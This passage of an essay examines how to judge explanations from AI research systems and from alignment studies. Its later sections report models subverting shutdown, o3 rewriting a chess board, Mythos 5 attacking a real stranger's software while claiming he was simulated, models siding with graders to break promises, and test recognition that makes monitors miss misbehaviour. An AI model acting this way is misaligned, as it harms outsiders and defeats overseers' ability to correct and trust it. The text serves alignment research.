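Co-Scientist's proposals have also been tested in the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement reports that drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells in a dish, and that tests in organoids (small clusters of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory) supported its suggested treatment targets for liver scarring. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed its conclusions.

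*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends asking which claim such a test supports. If a drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish, the result supports the claim that the drug kills those cells, but it doesn't show that the drug helps patients or that the system's account of why it works is true. Nature Asia likewise notes that Robin's proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

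These successes are also partly due to human experts. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided the leukaemia work and decided which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test first. The results therefore measure the system together with the experts, who might have picked good candidates even from a worse list.

### Why a hit rate needs a base rate

Suppose a laboratory tests 40 candidates that a model proposed, and 12 of them work. To judge that result, we need to know how many would have worked without the model. In this invented case, the laboratory also tests 40 candidates drawn at random from the same catalogue:

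| Source of candidates | Tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Random draw | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The model has tripled the hit rate. A laboratory choosing candidates at random would need about 120 tests to get 12 hits, so the model has saved about 80 tests. If 12 of the random candidates had also worked, the model would have saved none.

If the 16 hits had fallen at random among the 80 candidates, the model's list would have received 12 or more of them only about 2.4 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the model's advantage. The size of that advantage is still uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two hit rates runs from just over 1 to about 8.5, so the model might be barely better than chance or much better.

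Testing random candidates also shows how often the experiment gives false positives. If it gives a false positive for 5% of useless candidates, testing 40 of them will produce about two hits.

However, a model could beat chance without its reasoning about mechanisms helping much. Suppose a simple rule, such as pairing drugs that already kill these cells on their own, gets 11 hits in 40. The model would still beat a random draw, but its reasoning about mechanisms would have added at most one hit. If experts choose which of the model's proposals to test, they should also choose from a list produced by the simple rule, without knowing which list is which. Otherwise, the model will get credit for the experts' skill in choosing.

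This at least doubles the laboratory's costs, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, already describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partly informative. Existing data can sometimes supply the base rate without new experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes BioDiscoveryAgent, a system that picks genes to alter and is benchmarked against completed experiments. If the data cover every gene, a tester can calculate exactly how often a random choice would succeed, though the model may have seen the data in training. Base rates would also be easier to estimate if researchers published their failures. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the Co-Scientist and Robin papers both call for better access to negative and unpublished results.

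Comparison with chance can change the verdict completely. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave two agents data from a smooth curve with a narrow peak hidden in a region that the starting data had missed. The peak covered 7 per cent of the range, and an agent could run two experiments in each of 12 rounds. These are the results over 32 trials:

| Way of choosing experiments | Trials that reached the peak | Trials that found the law |
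|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 22% |
| Random choice | 82% (calculated) | – |
| Middle of the widest gap | 100% | – |

Compared with the last two rows, reaching the peak in 59 per cent of trials is a weaker result than it might otherwise seem for a hard problem. Random choice and gap-filling can't replace the agents because they propose no laws, but neither agent ever found the law without measuring inside the peak.

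GPT-6.1-Sol did badly because it usually tested where its leading equations' predictions differed most, the strategy that had helped Zhao and colleagues' agent so much. Here the leading equations were all smooth curves, because the scoring rule favoured simple equations and no data yet justified adding a peak. They were a bad lot whose predictions were similar in the region where all of them were wrong, so the agent had no reason to test there.

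### Whether choosing plausible hypotheses narrows science

Something similar could happen to a whole field if scientists use models to propose hypotheses and then pursue the most plausible ones. Bao and colleagues found some narrowing in the proposals themselves. For a given paper, the 19 models that answer without written reasoning tended to suggest similar hypotheses, while hypotheses from the seven reasoning models were as varied as those from the human authors. If everyone in a field used the same reasoning model, their hypotheses might still be less varied than those the seven produced together.

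All 26 models proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors, who did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers. A null hypothesis here predicts that an effect people expect is absent. In 90.6 per cent of the papers where the authors proposed one, none of the models did. Some authors may have had preliminary results, unavailable to the models, that pointed to a null. But the gap remained when the models received the paper's introduction or could search the web.

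Bao and colleagues suspect that the training text is partly the cause, because researchers seldom publish null results. IBE itself may also contribute, because a hypothesis like "the drug has no effect" offers no mechanism and unifies nothing. A reasoner who looks for lovely explanations will tend to pass over it, even when it is true.

Scientists could then narrow the range further, because they prefer probable hypotheses. This preference makes sense when a failed experiment is expensive, but the hypothesis most worth accepting isn't always the one most worth testing. A laboratory that always tested its most probable hypothesis would get many successes but learn little from each. By the entropy measure used earlier, a decisive test of a hypothesis that is 50 per cent probable yields 1 bit of information, while a test of one that is 90 per cent probable yields an average of only 0.47 bits.

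The published literature gives weak evidence that narrowing is under way. Bao and colleagues examined about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising, but fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in medicine. Medical papers also became more alike after 2022. The study doesn't identify which papers involved language models, and abstracts don't show what the researchers originally expected. Larger datasets could also have made null results rarer. Polishing by language models seems unlikely to explain the drop, because the share of null statements didn't change when Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts.

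#### Recovering abandoned alternatives

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that language models could instead widen the search, because their training text also includes theories and methods that scientists dropped. A model could match these with current problems far more thoroughly than any person. Mabrok adds that a model has no career to protect and no years of training in one method to lose, so it might take seriously an approach that went out of fashion for social reasons.

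Mabrok's main example is the theory of how wings produce lift. The standard theory applies to wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague derived lift from Hertz's principle of least curvature, a nineteenth-century idea that few modern physics textbooks mention. Their derivation gives the standard result as a special case. The pioneers of flight didn't use the principle, although they could have.

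The example shows that the old literature contains useful ideas, but a person found this one after years of studying the history of mechanics, and Mabrok reports no test of whether a model can do the same. The missing null hypotheses also count against the idea that models are free of scientists' habits, since models seem to inherit at least the habit of not publishing failures. Recovering old ideas wouldn't solve the problem of unconceived alternatives, because a model can recover only what somebody once wrote down. Mabrok also acknowledges the opposite risk, that AI will make work within existing theories so productive that nobody has a reason to abandon them.

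A time-split test could check the optimistic claim. The tester would ask a model whose training text ends before Taha's 2022 paper how a wing without a sharp edge produces lift, and see whether it proposes Hertz's principle. This test also needs a base rate, because a model that suggests a forgotten principle for every problem will sometimes be right. The tester should therefore count how many of the model's other suggestions of forgotten principles fail.

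## Judging explanations in AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Researchers can't look up a model's aim, so they usually infer it from behaviour that several causes would explain. If a model disables the program that would switch it off, it may value its own survival, it may be trying to finish its task, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Here too, researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against, but they have an advantage over most biologists because they can run the same subject a thousand times and change one circumstance.

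### Why a model resisted shutdown

Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and told them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that request immediately, which meant losing the chance to submit its answers. The experimenters ran each version 1,000 times:

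| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down once it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates how often the model resisted, because trying to submit the answers early also counted as a failure to comply.

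The model complied in all 1,000 runs of the version in which it faced replacement, and in all 1,000 runs of the version in which the work was already done, so the true failure rate in each is probably below 0.3 per cent. A strong drive for self-preservation should have produced the most resistance in the first version and some in the second. An explanation based on the task fits the results much better. In the version with an 84 per cent compliance rate, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

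That still leaves two explanations: the model may have been unsure which instruction took priority, or it may have been determined to finish the task. Clearer instructions could reduce resistance in either case. Palisade tried a prompt saying that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and *shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer wording reduced the resistance without ending it. A model that was only confused should have complied. Google DeepMind's successful wording also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore be unrelated to priorities.

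A commenter on the post objected to "ambiguity" as the explanation. The commenter argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model may resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. On this view, the model may have reasoned this way here but given more weight to an explicit order. One of the investigators replied that the results can be explained by the model's reasoning about this task, and are not evidence of a general habit of self-preservation learned in training. Testing between these views would require a model with no task at stake and no instruction about shutdown. The last row of the table comes close, but the model in that case had an order to shut down. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain.

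The original list of explanations may also have been a bad lot, meaning that it left out the true one. In a third of the failures in the first version, and 89 per cent of those in the second, the model's output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. If the model took the notice for part of the puzzle, neither self-preservation nor confusion about priorities explains the failure.

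### The warning from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange, which suggested that he just kept signing until he got the treat.

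Summerfield and colleagues complain of anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated language in alignment research. One of their examples is a study of models cheating at chess, which counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although such moves may just be bad. They accept the study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

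They also propose a control for experiments in which a model must both complete a task "at all costs" and shut down. They would tell a model to recommend one dessert, but also tell it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers as much about desserts as about shutdown, the wavering shows how models handle contradictory instructions and is not evidence that they want to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues' advice to prefer mundane explanations relies on simplicity, which can mislead. "The model was following instructions" is a better explanation only if those instructions would often produce the behaviour, which researchers need to measure. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster on stage doesn't predict crimes at home. The comparison is fair for a model that only writes text, but an agent with internet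 access can harm people while playing a part, whether or not it has goals of its own. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk is serious.

### An attack on real people

A year later, an incident at their own institution, the UK AI Security Institute, gave researchers a real case. In July 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises in which it had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run it tried to slip harmful code into software maintained by a stranger, whom it described as a simulated character in the exercise.

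*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations for an attack by Mythos 5. One is that the model made an honest mistake, in which case better information would have prevented the attack. The other is "motivated reasoning", in which the model concludes that its target is simulated because that conclusion lets it carry on.

During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer.

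If a mistaken belief caused the attacks, they should have stopped as the answers changed. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

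Mistaken belief alone can't explain that, but inattention might, since a model focused on a task may not reason about whether its target is real until someone raises the question. Only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm, depending on the model.

The evidence for motivated reasoning comes mostly from the bad arguments in Mythos 5's answers. It noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A person who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is about equally likely under both hypotheses and should hardly have changed their probabilities. Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable Claude models, which makes lack of ability a less likely cause. It also became more inclined to call the maintainer simulated as the task went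 on, without evidence to justify the change.

All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because Järviniemi and colleagues drew up the list themselves, knowing that the maintainer was real, and poor arguments for a true conclusion are easy to overlook. The model might also have a general habit of suspecting simulations. A tester could check for this habit with an exercise that the model is allowed to complete only if its target is real. Motivated reasoning should then produce bad arguments for "real", while the habit would still produce bad arguments for "simulated".

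Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
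| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the main reason GPT-5.5 gave for holding back was that the attack was difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that its tools were returning invented results.

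The newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5, possibly because Anthropic had improved their alignment. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from this suspicion. Their study has the counts and comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, but it still relies heavily on written reasoning.

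### Planting the answer

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and investigators try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues held such a game with a model trained to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that rate answers during training. Three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed could only converse with the model and couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data.

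Such a game measures coverage and selection together, but the organisers could score them separately by asking each team for its full list of suspected aims. However, a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because somebody had to describe it clearly enough to train a model to have it.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, supply a different kind of answer key for failures of AI agents. They annotated 170 failed runs by hand, marking the critical step and the type of failure in each. Their diagnostic system works out rules that a run should obey, checks every step against them and logs the violations with the evidence. An LLM judge then uses the log to pick the critical step. On average, the system located that step 75 per cent more accurately than earlier methods. This is a relative improvement, so a rise in accuracy from 20 to 35 per cent would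 count as 75 per cent.

The answer key in AgentRx consists of human judgements, which could be wrong in a way that a planted aim cannot. It also identifies where a run went wrong more than why. If we knew that Mythos 5's critical step was deciding to approach the maintainer, we still wouldn't know whether the model was mistaken, inattentive or biased.

AI investigators already work on a scale that people can't match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others of similar severity.

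Finding all four is encouraging, but a reviewer that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. An earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewer finds.

### Whose approval a model seeks

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed around two explanations of a model's good behaviour. During training, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. The model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects the grader to reward that behaviour. The two explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

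To separate them, Højmark and colleagues make the model believe that the grader and the developers disagree, by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, that describe a world in which they do. They don't state the disagreement in the prompt because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, because the model might imitate any behaviour they described.

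An earlier version planted only one party's preference and failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The current method trains two copies of a model. One learns that the grader wants a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, while the other party wants the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which each copy uses f, the measure is

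gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln [R / (1 − R)], the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest:

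| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the leadership and the grader wanted opposite things. The grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version.

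The coding tests count against the possibility that the late version just responds more strongly to any document. During training, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose, while its choices between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. A further test used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Training it to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

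The experiment doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, since that model also had safety training. It leaves open two explanations of reward-seeking. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other aim. Both explanations predict the same choices while a grader is watching. Without a grader, a model with another aim would have less reason to behave well. To tell the explanations apart, the next experiment would have to convince the model that nobody will ever score its answers.

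### When AI systems choose the explanation

The TasteVal results suggest that models can choose AI research experiments more efficiently than experts, so developers will probably let them do more of this work, as they have already begun to do. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to run their simulated scenarios, including those that tested other Claude models and Opus 5 itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, includes Claude's review of that assessment.

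AI investigators may share blind spots. Suppose three of them each miss 20 per cent of hidden aims. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same aim only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If similar training leads them to miss the same aims, the figure is 20 per cent, and the second and third investigators increase confidence in the result without finding anything new. Auditing games can measure this overlap if the organisers record which aims each investigator misses, not just how many.

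A model under investigation can also supply a persuasive but false explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. An AI investigator that reads "this target is simulated" may accept the claim as an honest mistake. It is safer to change the evidence, run the model again and check whether the attacks stop, because a fluent justification doesn't affect that result.

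An investigator may also have a stake in which explanation is accepted. A reward-seeking model that examined other models would favour whichever explanation it expected its graders to score highly. If developers gave higher scores to reports that cleared their products, the model would learn to clear them, even if it had no tendency to protect other models.

People have such interests too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later withdrew. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. The misconfiguration was real, but it explains only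 how the models could reach the internet, so it doesn't compete with explanations of why they attacked what they found there.

### How far present evidence rules out misalignment

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, partly because they do well on its alignment tests. Good results have at least three explanations: the model is aligned, it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, or it recognises tests and behaves well in them.

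The last possibility can make a good result almost uninformative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model can't recognise the test, it passes 40 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 4 per cent. If it usually recognises the test, it might pass 95 per cent of the time, and a pass then lowers the probability only to 9.6 per cent.

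Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

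METR therefore accepts Anthropic's conclusion but not the explanation that would let it hold as models improve. If the models are safe because they are weak, the conclusion will stop holding as they become more capable. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

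### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", an investigator without goals of its own. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Developers would train it to explain what people and agents do, including deceptive agents, rather than to imitate or please anyone.

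It would not perform IBE as the textbook rule describes it, because it would never accept one theory and discard the others. It would give each theory a posterior probability and average their predictions. For the probability that an action does harm, this means

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Bengio and colleagues want to use such probabilities as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. Suppose an agent like Mythos 5 proposes an attack, and the guardrail gives a 90 per cent probability to the theory that the target is simulated and 10 per cent to the theory that it is a real person. If the attack would be harmless in a simulation but has an 80 per cent chance of harming a real person, the overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the attack, whereas an investigator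 that simply accepted the best explanation, that the target is simulated, would let it go ahead.

The protection depends on the 10 per cent estimate being accurate. If the guardrail had assigned a 99.9 per cent probability to a simulation, the estimated risk would be 0.08 per cent and the attack would pass. Bengio and colleagues answer that the right probabilities would be the only optimal solution to the system's training problem, so more computing power should bring it closer to them. They also worry that predictions can influence events, as an election forecast might, so they suggest asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect.

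Van Fraassen's objection also applies to a Scientist AI, since a danger that none of its theories predicts gets a probability close to zero. Its judgments also depend on its priors, which Bengio and colleagues expect to favour honest theories over ones with hidden agendas. That expectation assumes that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Unlike the models in ProteinWorld, a Scientist AI would have to supply the theories and the numbers itself.

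*AI and World Models* (2026), a later discussion, points out that the Scientist AI proposal doesn't explicitly say what the world model covers, so it may or may not include people's social and mental lives. If the model left these out, the system could hardly judge whether an agent was deceiving someone. Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, but auditing games would directly test any working version. The organisers would give it transcripts from models with planted aims and check how much probability it assigned to the right aim, including in cases where no earlier investigator had proposed that aim.
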